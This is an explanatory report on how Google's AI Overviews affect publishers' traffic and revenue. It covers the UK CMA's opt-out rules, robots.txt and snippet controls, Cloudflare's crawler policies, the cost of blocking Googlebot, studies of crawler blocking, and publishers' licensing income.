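People who type a site's name into Google nearly always want its homepage, so their clicks raise the click rate for ordinary results. For articles, AI links have the higher click rate. This gives some support to Reid's May 2024 claim that a link in an AI Overview gets more clicks than the same page would as an ordinary listing. It doesn't fully test the claim, because she was comparing results for the same search, and a page can appear in AI summaries for some searches and in ordinary results for quite different ones. An ordinary listing may also have a low click rate because an AI Overview sits above it.

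Wilson-Beales points out that the new reports cannot show how many visits AI summaries have displaced. It is also unclear whether the reports count clicks on Top Stories headlines that appear inside an AI Overview. If they do, some of the higher click rates may come from Top Stories, an older feature that publishers already valued. Google reports AI features separately in Discover, where Wilson-Beales found that they accounted for a large share of most publishers' appearances but a much smaller share of their clicks.

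Google still has not published the yearly totals behind its "relatively stable" claim, the growth in searches, the number of quality clicks, or a breakdown of which kinds of site have gained and lost. It gives the December data to each site's owner separately, and other software cannot yet collect it automatically, so adding up results across hundreds of publishers means persuading each one to export its reports by hand.

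## Can a publisher refuse AI summaries and stay in Google Search?

A publisher can refuse AI summaries and stay in Google Search if Google offers it the opt-out, which Google began testing with some British website owners on 3 June 2026. Since 3 December, British rules have required Google to respect a publisher's refusal in the AI answers it shows to people in the United Kingdom. Publishers elsewhere depend on Google to extend the opt-out to them. No large publisher appears to have announced using it.

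If a publisher opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from other sites' pages and show it above the publisher's ordinary link.

### What each control stops

Google had several controls before the opt-out, but each either left a site in AI summaries or made its ordinary listing worse.

| Control | Ordinary results | AI summaries | Training of Google's AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against Googlebot in robots.txt | Pages drop out | Pages drop out | Googlebot collects nothing new |
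| Google-Extended | No change | No change | Pages stay out |
| nosnippet tag | Headline without any text | Pages stay out | No change |
| max-snippet tag | Shorter text | Google can use less of the page | No change |
| New opt-out | No change | Pages stay out | No change |

A site uses a text file called robots.txt to list the pages each crawler may read. A rule can cover the whole site or a single folder, so the gardening magazine could block Googlebot from its advice pages and leave the rest open. But those pages would then disappear from ordinary search results as well as from AI summaries.

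Hobo Web's *Cloudflare’s AI block could shut out Google next week* explains that Google-Extended is an instruction in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Googlebot still fetches the pages, but the instruction restricts their use in training Google's Gemini models and in answers outside Search, such as those of the Gemini assistant. Articles from a publisher that uses Google-Extended can therefore still appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The British regulator found that publishers were unsure how the setting worked in practice.

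A nosnippet tag in a page's code stops Google from showing any of the page's text under the headline and from using the page for AI summaries. Before the opt-out, this was the only way to keep a page completely out of AI summaries but still in ordinary results. But readers see a bare headline among results that describe what they contain, so they have less reason to click.

The max-snippet tag sets a maximum number of characters instead. If the gardening magazine sets it to 160, Google can show up to 160 characters of the article and use no more than that in a summary. This limit protects a long investigation better than it protects practical advice. Many readers would need no more than "Feed the lawn in spring, dig out the dandelions and reseed the bare patches", which is under 80 characters.

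Google pointed out in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its older snippet and image-preview controls also apply to AI Overviews. But publishers wanted to refuse the summary without losing the snippet.

A new switch in Search Console lets publishers opt out of AI summaries and stay in Google Search. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. A site that opts out gets no links or visits from these features, but Google says it will not use the choice as a ranking signal anywhere else. The switch does not cover AI training, as Search Engine World's *Google Webmaster?* points out, so a publisher that objects to both uses also has to block Google-Extended.

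Google sometimes shows Top Stories inside an AI Overview, and news publishers that opt out could lose their place there. Shehata, a search specialist quoted by Search Engine Journal, thinks this is likely. Google has not confirmed it, and its help page doesn't cover what happens to an older feature that appears inside an AI one.

### Why one crawler left publishers with all or nothing

A website can block a crawler by name, but it can't control what the crawler's owner does with a page after copying it. OpenAI has a crawler that collects pages only for training, so a site can block that one and still allow OpenAI's search crawler. Googlebot makes a single copy, which Google uses both to rank the page and to supply material for AI summaries. A publisher that blocked Googlebot to keep its pages out of the summaries also lost its ranking in search. According to PPC Land (2026), publishers faced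 this choice for about eighteen months.

Many publishers, along with Cloudflare, asked the British regulator, the CMA, to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then block the AI crawler themselves. They could also see in their server records how often Google collected material for AI. Some publishers thought this would help them negotiate a price.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) rejected the idea of a separate crawler because of its cost. The CMA thought separate crawlers and better settings would be about equally effective. But a second crawler covering the whole web would repeat much of the work of Googlebot, which accounted for roughly half of all web crawling in May 2025. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group replied that the extra load on their servers would not matter much. The CMA answered that even a small cost per site becomes large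 across all the sites in Google's index.

The regulator also argued that publishers would still have to trust Google if it used separate crawlers. Google would still hold the copy it had made for search, and only an inspection of its internal systems could show that it had not used that copy for AI. This is a good argument, but when the CMA rejected separation, publishers lost the chance to learn anything from their own records about how Google uses their pages. With one crawler, they have to rely on Google's reports and the CMA's checks.

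### Google's engineering objections

While the CMA was consulting on the rules in early 2026, Google said it was exploring a specific opt-out for AI features. It warned that new controls must avoid "breaking Search" and giving people a fragmented or confusing experience.

In its more technical submissions to the regulator, Google argued that letting publishers withdraw individual pages would force it to constantly re-crawl the web, which would burden both Google and the publishers. It also objected to letting publishers keep their pages out of fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. Google said it used the same models to judge pages' relevance, so leaving pages out could make it rank them less accurately.

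Google faces some real difficulty in excluding withdrawn pages, because a single AI Mode request can involve hundreds of searches and it has to leave the pages out every time. But it already does something similar for pages with a nosnippet tag. The CMA noted that Google offered page-by-page controls in other contexts and found no evidence that adding one here would require more crawling.

Google later told the regulator that page-level controls were feasible but would take nine months. The simpler site-wide switch was ready for testing on the day the CMA announced its decision. Google's warnings about the burden of an opt-out therefore look overstated, at least for grounding. Training is harder to reverse. Google said it could not remove material from a model already trained on it, and the CMA accepted this, so an opt-out from training applies only to future training.

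### The British requirement

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can impose binding rules on a company it has designated as having "strategic market status", a form of lasting market power, in a digital activity. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, proposed rules on publishers' content on 28 January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. They were its first such rules for Google.

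The legal text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It requires Google to do the following:

- give publishers effective controls to keep their search content out of both the training and the grounding of its generative AI, inside and outside Search;
- let them withdraw a folder or a single page from the grounding of AI summaries, as well as a whole site;
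- refrain from getting around a publisher's refusal by obtaining the same content elsewhere;
- explain how it uses publishers' content, and give them detailed figures on how readers engage with it in AI summaries;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them;
- refrain from preventing publishers from using the controls or penalising them for it, for example by ranking them lower.

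Most of these rules came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the page-level control. The rules run until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws them.

The page-level control could matter more than the others, because few publishers want to treat all their articles alike. A newspaper might get valuable visits from links in AI summaries about local events, but lose readers when Google summarises its recipes. A site-wide switch would make it allow summaries of both or neither, whereas the page-level control would let it withhold only the recipes. It could also withhold a random half of the recipes and compare visits to the two halves, which would give it much better evidence than a guess based on the site's total traffic.

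The rules on information may also help settle the dispute over whether clicks from AI summaries are better than ordinary ones. Google told the CMA that publishers already had the tools to judge this. The CMA disagreed and wants Google to label each visit so that a publisher can tell whether it came from an AI feature or another part of Search. The gardening magazine could then check its own records to see which readers stay longer or subscribe.

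The CMA followed up on 17 June with its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Together with the ban on penalties, this gives a publisher two grounds for complaint if its ranking falls after it opts out. It would still be hard to prove that opting out caused the fall, because rankings change for many other reasons.

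### What the regulator left out

Publishers had asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some feel they have to appear in AI Overviews, which are at the top of the page, but might prefer to stay out of AI Mode. The CMA decided that separate controls would make the choice too complicated. Google had argued that the two features increasingly work as one. That argument has been more plausible since May 2026, when Google let readers go straight from an overview into AI Mode.

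Some publishers also wanted Google to ask permission before using their pages in AI. The CMA chose an opt-out, so Google may use a publisher's pages unless the publisher opts out. Google may also keep using open-source datasets, which are collections of web content that anyone can download, even when they contain pages a publisher has opted out. The Financial Times, DMG Media and others objected that this would let Google ignore their choice. The CMA replied that these datasets are open to everyone and that its rules cover what Google collects through its search crawlers.

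If Reuters opted out, Google could probably still summarise its stories from the websites of Reuters customers that publish them. The ban on getting around a refusal probably does not cover this, because each customer is a separate publisher and may have made a different choice.

The requirement does not make Google pay for anything. The CMA expects publishers to be in a stronger bargaining position once they can refuse AI summaries, and has said it may bring forward work on fair terms if that does not happen. It repeated this to Parliament, saying it stood ready to work on "payment for content if needed".

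### Does opting out bring readers back?

A publisher that opts out alone probably wins back few readers. The experiments that removed AI Overviews hid them completely, so searchers saw only the ordinary results. But when one publisher opts out, Google usually still shows a summary, written from other pages.

In the earlier example, an AI Overview sends the gardening magazine 50 readers but stops 200 others from opening its ordinary link. If the magazine opts out, it loses the 50 visits from the overview, though some of those readers may use the ordinary link instead. Most of the other 200 will still get their answer from the overview, which now relies on a rival's advice about weeds. To match its earlier traffic, the magazine would need 50 readers from the two groups combined to open its ordinary link.

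Opting out would have more effect if Google could not find the same information elsewhere. If a newspaper withheld an exclusive investigation, or a site withheld its own laboratory tests of air purifiers, the AI summary might be worse or not appear at all. Most lawn advice is available from other sites. Google would have much less to work with if every gardening site opted out at once, but a single magazine cannot make that happen.

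The CMA considered this competition between publishers when it decided whom the rules should protect. The rules cover publishers anywhere in the world, as long as Google shows the AI answer to someone in the United Kingdom. If only British publishers could refuse, their readers might go to American rivals that could not refuse.

However, the requirement covers only a small part of an American publisher's audience. People Inc. could use it to keep Better Homes & Gardens out of AI overviews shown in the UK, but the CMA has no authority over searches in the United States. The CMA left Google free to apply a publisher's choice outside the UK as well.

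The site described earlier that left Google's AI features estimated that they had been sending it about a fifth of its clicks. It is only one site, but a publisher that needs every visit may also be wary of losing that share by trying the same thing.

### Who has opted out?

Some sites may have opted out without announcing it, and a publisher that is negotiating with Google has reason to keep quiet. Better figures may follow, because Google must include data on the use of each control in its compliance reports to the CMA, which are due every six months in the first year. The regulator expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version of these reports.

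The reluctance was already visible at an industry conference in London on 30 June. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that speakers urged publishers to experiment with the controls. The panel included Josh Muncke of The Economist, Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail, and Eugene Huang, who co-founded Prorata, an AI company that sponsored the panel. Huang called the CMA's ruling "pretty historic" but acknowledged that it didn't give publishers everything they wanted.

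Publishers that sign one of Google's new AI deals may have to give up the opt-out. According to the summary at the top of Tobitt's article, the deals mean publishers can't opt out. In the article itself, Tobitt writes only that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they left AI Overviews, citing a New York Post report of 26 June. Google's contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether every deal includes such a condition.

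Paying publishers only if they stay in AI Overviews might conflict with the British rules, which forbid Google to prevent publishers from using the controls or to penalise them for it. The CMA says the rules are partly meant to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside ordinary search, and such a payment looks like an incentive.

Google could reply that a company that pays to use articles in AI answers can reasonably expect to use them there. The penalties given as examples in the rules also concern how a site is treated in ordinary search, not whether it gets a contract. The CMA hopes that publishers will reach more paid agreements with Google, but it does not appear to have ruled on the question.

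The opt-out gives small publishers little bargaining power, because Google is unlikely to notice if one of them leaves. Search Engine World calls it "the appearance of choice", since a small site can either supply material for the AI answers that keep readers away or become less visible. That describes a small site's commercial position fairly well, but it is too dismissive of the control itself, which does stop Google from using a site's pages in those answers.

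### The opt-out outside the United Kingdom

Google said in June that it would test the control in the United Kingdom before offering it to website owners worldwide, but gave no date. The marketing agency Herdl says some site owners in the United States and other countries have since reported seeing it in Search Console.

This suggests that Google has widened the test, but it is not evidence of a general launch. Herdl relies on individual reports, and Google does not appear to have announced the switch for all American publishers. In August, the head of People Inc. still treated leaving AI summaries and leaving Search as the same decision.

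Google has practical reasons to offer the control everywhere. PPC Land notes that Google-Extended already works worldwide, and the CMA observed that applying the new rules more broadly could save Google from running different systems in different countries. But Google would be doing this voluntarily, so publishers without a regulator behind them would have less protection if it later changed the terms. Cases in other countries may eventually strengthen that protection.

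### Cloudflare's plan to block Googlebot

Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, also tried to put pressure on Google. On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* new default settings that would take effect on 15 September. The settings divided AI-related crawlers into search crawlers, training crawlers, and agents that fetch pages for a particular person. On new domains, pages with advertisements would admit search crawlers but block the other two categories.

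The plan would have affected Google because Cloudflare intended to apply the strictest relevant rule to any crawler with several purposes. Cloudflare says Googlebot collects pages for both search and training. A site that had asked Cloudflare to block only AI training would therefore have blocked Googlebot too, and risked losing its place in Google's results. Cloudflare would have treated Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers, Applebot and Bingbot, the same way.

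According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare also planned to move existing customers on its free plan to the new defaults if they had not changed their settings by the deadline. Site owners could opt out, but those who missed the notices might have lost search visits. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, hoped the plan would encourage companies to separate their crawlers.

Cloudflare dropped that part of the plan before it took effect. In August it began writing customers' preferences into robots.txt, and sites with advertising now refuse AI training by default, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). On 15 September, Cloudflare presented a shared arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft (*Have it both ways*, 2026). Cloudflare labels their crawlers "Accountable" and lets them in for search, with a request in robots.txt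 not to use the pages for training.

Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes four settings that customers can now choose from:

| Setting for AI training | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Crawlers used only for training |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted, with a request not to train | Blocked |
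| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked on the whole site | Blocked on the whole site |

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites had blocked AI training, and the company converted those blocks into the new request. Fewer than 1% block search crawlers. Google and Apple already honour the request, but Bing does not yet, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft aims to add support in early 2027. Until then, robots.txt gives sites that choose this setting no assurance that Microsoft will keep their pages out of training.

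The new arrangement does not keep a site out of AI summaries. Cloudflare's search category includes any crawler that indexes pages to answer questions about them later, which covers crawling for AI Overviews as well as for ordinary results. A publisher that allows Googlebot for search still needs Google's own opt-out or a nosnippet tag to refuse the summaries.

Cloudflare is testing a line in robots.txt that permits crawlers to index a page, quote an excerpt and link back, but not to summarise or reproduce it. The line is only a request, and Google does not appear to have promised to follow it. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* questioned whether Google would comply with an earlier version, which included a signal against using pages as input for AI answers.

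Cloudflare's strictest setting, "Block", has become riskier for publishers that want to stay in search. It used to exempt Googlebot because blocking it could reduce a site's search visits, but since 15 September it has blocked Googlebot completely. When Rijo compared Cloudflare's pages later that month, the documentation still listed the July rules and did not mention the milder "Disallow AI Training" setting. A customer who relied on the documentation could have chosen "Block" without knowing about the alternative.

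## What would a publisher lose by blocking Google entirely?

A publisher that gets a quarter of its visits from Google would lose most of those visits, and perhaps a fifth of what its websites earn from visitors, if it blocked Googlebot. The loss shrinks as Google sends fewer readers, but blocking makes financial sense only if the publisher gains something in return, such as a licence fee. No large publisher appears to have blocked Google entirely, so nobody has measured the loss.

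### Adding up the cost

People Inc. got about 25% of its traffic from Google in early 2026. A smaller company with the same share and 400 million visits a year would get 100 million of them from Google. If every thousand visits earned $25 from advertising and shopping commissions, its websites would earn $10 million a year, including $2.5 million from Google's visitors.

Some of those visitors would still come if the company blocked Googlebot. Someone who searches for a magazine by name can use its app or type its address instead, but a person asking how to prune a rose will open whichever page Google offers. If one in five finds another way to the site, the company keeps 20 million of the 100 million visits and loses $2 million a year.

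A publisher that blocked Google entirely would win back few readers from AI summaries, like one that opts out alone. It would also disappear from Google Discover, which uses the same index. A newspaper with many Discover readers could lose much more traffic than it gets from search.

Blocking Google also means fewer new subscribers. If one in 10,000 of the 80 million lost visits would have led to a $50 subscription, the company would lose 8,000 subscriptions, worth $400,000 in the first year and more later if people renewed.

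The company might offset these losses by persuading Google to pay for its content. Suppose it plans to block Google for one year and then return whatever happens, and it estimates a one-in-five chance of winning a three-year licence. Leaving subscriptions aside, the licence would have to be worth about $3.3 million a year, a third of everything its websites earn, to justify the $2 million loss (0.2 × 3 × $3.3 million). With an even chance of a deal, $1.3 million a year would be enough.

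There is little evidence on how likely a publisher is to win a fee by blocking Google. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, publicised the magazine's analysis of which AI crawlers to block. Several AI companies then contacted him, but he told Digiday that nothing came of the talks. Google already pays more than 200 publishers for AI use of their content, according to PPC Land, and it reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from such deals if they left AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks Googlebot could therefore lose a fee.

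### If Google's traffic keeps falling

In the table below, the same invented company gets fewer and fewer visits from Google, while its other 300 million visits stay the same. As before, one in five Google visitors finds another way to the site, and the chance of a three-year licence is one in five.

| Yearly visits from Google | Share of all visits | Yearly loss from blocking | Licence fee needed to break even |
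|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 25% | $2.0 million | $3.3 million a year |
| 70 million | 19% | $1.4 million | $2.3 million a year |
| 40 million | 12% | $0.8 million | $1.3 million a year |
| 10 million | 3% | $0.2 million | $0.3 million a year |

Blocking costs less in each successive row of the table, but without a licence it always costs something, so The Economist's argument that "traffic is still traffic" holds throughout. At 40 million visits, the company is already earning $1.5 million a year less than before, and blocking Google would add to that loss. But as traffic falls, a publisher has less to lose by blocking, so it can take the gamble for a smaller licence fee or with a lower chance of getting one.

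The loss may shrink faster than in the table. AI Overviews mostly take clicks from people who want information, so the remaining visitors are more likely to know the publisher's name and to find it without Google. If half of them reached the site without Google once visits had fallen to 40 million, blocking would cost $0.5 million a year instead of $0.8 million.

People Inc.'s published figures allow a rough estimate of what it would lose. Its digital revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $289 million, and 43% of that did not depend on visits to its sites, according to the Japanese trade article *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026). The remaining $165 million or so did. If Google supplied 21% of visits, as in the previous quarter, and its visitors earned the company as much as other visitors, about $35 million a quarter came from Google's traffic. Rijo reports that all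 of People Inc.'s licensing brought in $52.7 million that quarter. To replace the lost income, Google would have to pay about two thirds as much as all the company's licensing customers combined.

The $35 million is probably too high, because visitors from search seem to be worth less than average. Google Search's share of People Inc.'s traffic had dropped from 54% to 24% by the third quarter of 2025, yet digital advertising revenue fell only 3%, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Rijo reports that a year later, advertising revenue fell 8% while visits to the core sites fell 26%. Higher prices explain part of the difference. A People Inc. executive said that good content was getting scarcer on the web and that advertisers were paying a growing premium for the company's pages, according to VideoWeek (2026).

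Fortune (2025) reported that Neil Vogel thought blocking Google was financially unviable in September 2025, when it supplied 25% to 30% of visits to his company's sites. In August 2026, when Google's share was 21%, he still preferred to stay on Google.

Search engines supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026). For a publisher deciding whether to leave Google, this share shows how much of its audience is at risk, though it is weak evidence of whether Google is sending fewer readers.

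### Newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

Publishers have far more experience blocking other companies' crawlers than Google's. Since May 2026, Dow Jones has told all bots to stay out of The Wall Street Journal and its other consumer news sites unless they are on an approved list. The Journal's list has more than 60 names, including search engine crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the Journal's parent company. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now refuse all bots by default. People Inc. blocks more than 30,000 bots outright but still lets Google in.

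Articles about what publishers lose by blocking often cite both a 23.1% fall in visits and a fall of about 7%. The two figures come from different versions of one paper by Zhao and Berman (2025), although PPC Land treats them as separate studies. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* reported the larger fall in December 2025, and an April 2026 revision, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, reported the smaller one.

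For the first version, they used old copies of robots.txt files from 30 newspaper websites to find the month in which each site first refused an OpenAI crawler. About 80% of the sites eventually did, starting in mid-2023. Because the sites blocked crawlers at different times, a site that had just blocked could be compared with sites that would block later. If one newspaper blocked in August and another in November, for example, the second shows how the first might have done in September without the block.

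Visits fell by 23.1% after blocking, according to estimates from Similarweb. Those estimates may count bots as visitors, so some of the fall could be lost visits from the blocked crawlers. Zhao and Berman therefore repeated the analysis with the research firm Comscore's records of desktop browsing by American households, which cover only people. Visits still fell by 13.9%, but the range of uncertainty runs from less than 3% to 24%.

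The study also covered 500 news sites of different sizes. The largest lost about 9% of their visits in the household data, while the next group, ranked 34th to 164th, gained about 60%. A robots.txt block seems unlikely to have caused a gain that large. The method may have picked up other differences between the sites, which is a reason to doubt the losses too.

In the revised paper, Zhao and Berman used weekly figures and added Semrush as a third source. They found that visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking, but the effect faded after about 20 weeks. The household data also suggested a fall but were too noisy to be clear. This version also has better checks. When Zhao and Berman gave the sites random blocking dates, they found no comparable fall, and a recent drop in traffic did not make a site more likely to block. The 7% is the more credible figure, though it is based on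 only 24 sites that blocked.

Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers that blocked chatbots' crawlers lost visitors because they appeared less often in AI answers, which made people less aware of them. Lost links from chatbots could hardly explain the fall, since chatbots sent publishers so few readers. But the awareness explanation is a guess, because the study did not measure how often AI answers mentioned the newspapers. PPC Land has also reported data showing that AI tools still cite sites that block their crawlers.

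Neither figure measures the effect of blocking Googlebot. None of the 24 newspapers changed its rules for Google's search crawler, so all kept their places in ordinary results, and Google could still use their pages in AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks Googlebot loses its search links directly, whatever happens to its reputation among chatbot users. The similarity between the 23.1% figure and the share of visits People Inc. gets from Google is a coincidence.

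A company with many titles could measure the loss at lower cost by blocking Google at only a few of them. USA Today Co., for example, could block Googlebot at ten randomly chosen local papers and compare their visits and revenue with those of the rest. This would show how many readers return by other routes, but not whether Google would pay to keep the whole company. The ten papers might also be slow to regain their old search rankings after the test.

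### Why publishers would have to leave together

When one publisher blocks Google, rival pages that ranked below its own move up and get many of its clicks, along with some of its future subscribers. Google still has an answer to show, so it has little reason to pay for the missing publisher's content.

Google may still get the publisher's reporting if other sites carry it, as they do Reuters stories. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 news publishers and found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions. The test included Google's Gemini but not AI Overviews.

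Google would be under more pressure to pay if many publishers left together, but a publisher could earn more by staying while the others left. Suppose ten companies like the invented one publish nearly all the good gardening advice on the web, and each expects a licence worth $3.3 million a year from Google if they all withdraw. Nine leave, and each loses 80 million visits. If half of those 720 million visits go to the tenth company, it earns an extra $9 million a year by staying, far more than the licence would have brought, and Google still has its advice to summarise. Each company has reason to fear that another will do this, so none wants to leave first.

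Google might still have enough pages even if many publishers blocked it, but the sites most likely to keep allowing it could be the least reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If the same pattern held for Googlebot, Google could still answer most questions about the news, but less accurately. Publishers would gain some bargaining power if people noticed the drop in accuracy, but errors that went unnoticed would harm readers.

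Publishers can't simply agree to leave Google at the same time. Competition law in the United States and Europe generally forbids rivals from jointly withholding supply to raise their price. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused court-appointed work until the city raised their fees. Publishers that jointly blocked Google until it paid could face a similar case. Each publisher is free to decide on its own to leave, and can learn what others are considering from interviews like those in the Journal. But regulators can also treat a public invitation to act together as unlawful.

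Working together on technical standards carries less legal risk. The SPUR Coalition, which major news organisations formed in 2026, is drawing up standards for AI licensing and content protection, and gained 30 members around June, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Common standards could make it easier for publishers to charge for their content, but they do not stop any member from letting Google use it for free.

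### Earlier withdrawals from Google

Axel Springer, which now owns Politico, tried a limited withdrawal in October 2014. It refused to let Google show text and pictures from four of its websites without payment, so Google showed only their headlines. After two weeks, the company said visits from Google Search had fallen by about 40% and those from Google News by about 80%. It then let Google use the material for free. Other German publishers in the same dispute had already agreed to this, so their fuller listings appeared beside Axel Springer's headlines.

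The Wall Street Journal fared better when it partly withdrew from Google in 2017 by no longer letting people who arrived from the search engine read its articles for free. Google's crawler could then see only the opening paragraphs, and the articles ranked lower. Bloomberg reported that traffic from Google fell 44% but the rate at which visitors became subscribers rose fourfold. A publisher that depends on advertising would have had no new subscriptions to offset the lost visits.

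Spanish publishers all lost Google News in December 2014, when Google closed the service in Spain because a law passed that year required news aggregators to pay publishers and did not let publishers waive the fee. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020), by Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, found that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at smaller sites. Google's ordinary search still listed the newspapers, which probably limited the damage.

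No Spanish newspaper could undercut the others by staying in Google News, yet Google still did not pay. It closed the service in Spain and reopened it only in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually. Google had said it showed no advertisements on Google News, so it gave up little by closing it. It would have more to lose if large publishers left Search, where it sells advertising next to the results.

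## What money is replacing the lost visitors?

Licensing fees and subscriptions are replacing some of the income publishers used to earn from Google's visitors, but mainly at large companies. In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc. gained more from licensing than it lost in the rest of its digital business. USA Today Co. and Ziff Davis did not earn enough new income to cover their losses. The New York Times, which earns most of its money from subscriptions, had a very good quarter. Google has begun paying some publishers for material in its AI products, but the payments reported so far are mostly small.

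### People Inc.: more licensing, less advertising

People Inc.'s digital revenue rose 2% to $288.5 million, its twelfth consecutive quarter of growth, even though visits to its core sites fell 26%. According to Rijo, digital advertising fell 8% and licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million. In the table below, the 2025 licensing figure is calculated from that 49% rise, and the second row is the rest of digital revenue.

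| People Inc.'s digital revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and other | $35.4 million | $52.7 million | +$17.3 million |
| Advertising and shopping commissions | $247.8 million | $235.8 million | −$12.0 million |
| Total | $283.2 million | $288.5 million | +$5.3 million |

If licensing had stayed level, digital revenue would have fallen by about 4%.

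The $52.7 million that People Inc. reports as "licensing and other" includes money from sources other than AI companies. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Meta and Apple News were both significant contributors. Apple News shows publishers' articles to readers inside Apple's own app, so that part of the money still comes from people reading articles. With this income, People Inc. is replacing some of its dependence on Google with dependence on other technology companies.

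Licensing is part of the 43% of digital revenue, about $124 million, that does not depend on visits to the company's sites. If that figure includes all the licensing revenue, the remaining $71 million came from other sources, including events, which 久遠 names alongside AI licences as a main source of growth.

Although digital revenue grew, digital adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some unusual costs, fell 2% to $72.0 million. The company had also hoped for faster revenue growth, projecting a mid- to high-single-digit percentage increase in digital revenue for the whole year, according to Quartr's *People Incorporated (PPLI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

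Print revenue fell 16%, or $25 million, which was almost five times the digital gain. The publishing business as a whole therefore shrank by 5%. People have been giving up printed magazines for years, so Google's AI summaries can't have caused much of the print loss, but they do make it harder for digital growth to offset it.

People Inc. is cutting 195 jobs. It had already cut 226 in October 2025, as Axios' *People Inc. laying off 226 people* (2025) reported. Neil Vogel told staff then that the company had hired 320 people in growing areas over the previous year and had more than 40 open positions. The 2025 cuts therefore partly reflected a change in the kinds of work the company needed.

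The company's parent, People Incorporated, reported a net loss of $687.5 million for the quarter. Nearly all of it came from a fall in the value of its shares in the casino company MGM Resorts, not from publishing.

### USA Today Co. and Ziff Davis: losses without a replacement

USA Today Co.'s revenue fell 7.4% to $519.2 million in the same quarter. Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026) reports digital revenue of $249.3 million, down 5.1%. Digital's share of revenue still rose from about 47% to 48%, because print and other revenue fell faster, by about 9%. The company expects the digital share to pass 50% during 2027, but that could happen even if digital revenue doesn't grow.

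The company's losses are concentrated in what it calls indirect digital advertising. Automated exchanges and recommendation services sell these advertisements, and the income depends on visitors from search. Quarterly income from them fell 32%, from about $37 million to $25 million, or an annual rate of roughly $100 million. Total digital revenue fell by about $13 million in the quarter, so the rest of the digital business was nearly level.

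Rijo reports that USA Today Co. blamed the decline on the loss of an advertising partner and a Google spam rule that took effect in June, as well as on Google's AI summaries. The rule forbids sites to interfere with the browser's back button, a trick that can keep readers from returning to the search results. Mike Reed, the chief executive, said that advertisers pay less to reach search visitors than to reach any of the company's other users, and that the decline was "happening a little faster than we would have liked".

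USA TODAY's digital-only subscription revenue rose for the third quarter in a row, and average revenue per subscriber reached a record $10.82, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026). *USAトゥデイ（旧ガネット）が1億ドルのコスト削減策と自社株買いを発表 対グーグル訴訟の損害賠償額9億100万ドルも判明* (久遠, 2026) reports that this average was 23% higher than a year earlier. The increase may come mostly from higher prices or fewer discounts. If digital-only subscription revenue grew by less than 23% over the same period, the company had fewer digital subscribers than a year earlier.

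Reed's main response was a programme to cut costs by $100 million a year, though it did not say how many jobs would go. Its adjusted EBITDA fell 36% to $36.6 million, about $21 million less than a year earlier. Savings of $25 million a quarter would more than cover that drop, but only if revenue stopped falling, and the company can't easily make the same cuts twice. It also owes $952.9 million, which leaves it less time to wait for new income to grow.

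The net loss narrowed from $39.2 million to $4.6 million, but 24/7 Wall St. notes that the result included gains from selling assets and a tax benefit. The smaller loss is therefore weak evidence that the newspapers' finances improved.

Ziff Davis is a useful comparison for People Inc. because its total revenue, $289.3 million, was almost the same as People Inc.'s digital revenue. Its income from advertising and performance marketing, such as commissions on sales, fell 7.7%, close to the 8% fall in People Inc.'s digital advertising. But Ziff Davis's total revenue fell 5.6%, while People Inc.'s digital revenue rose 2%.

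Licensing probably explains much of that difference. Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, said the company was open to licensing deals but was waiting for clarity from its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. If it wins, it may be able to charge more than publishers that signed early. Meanwhile, it is developing apps, video, email and shopping through social media.

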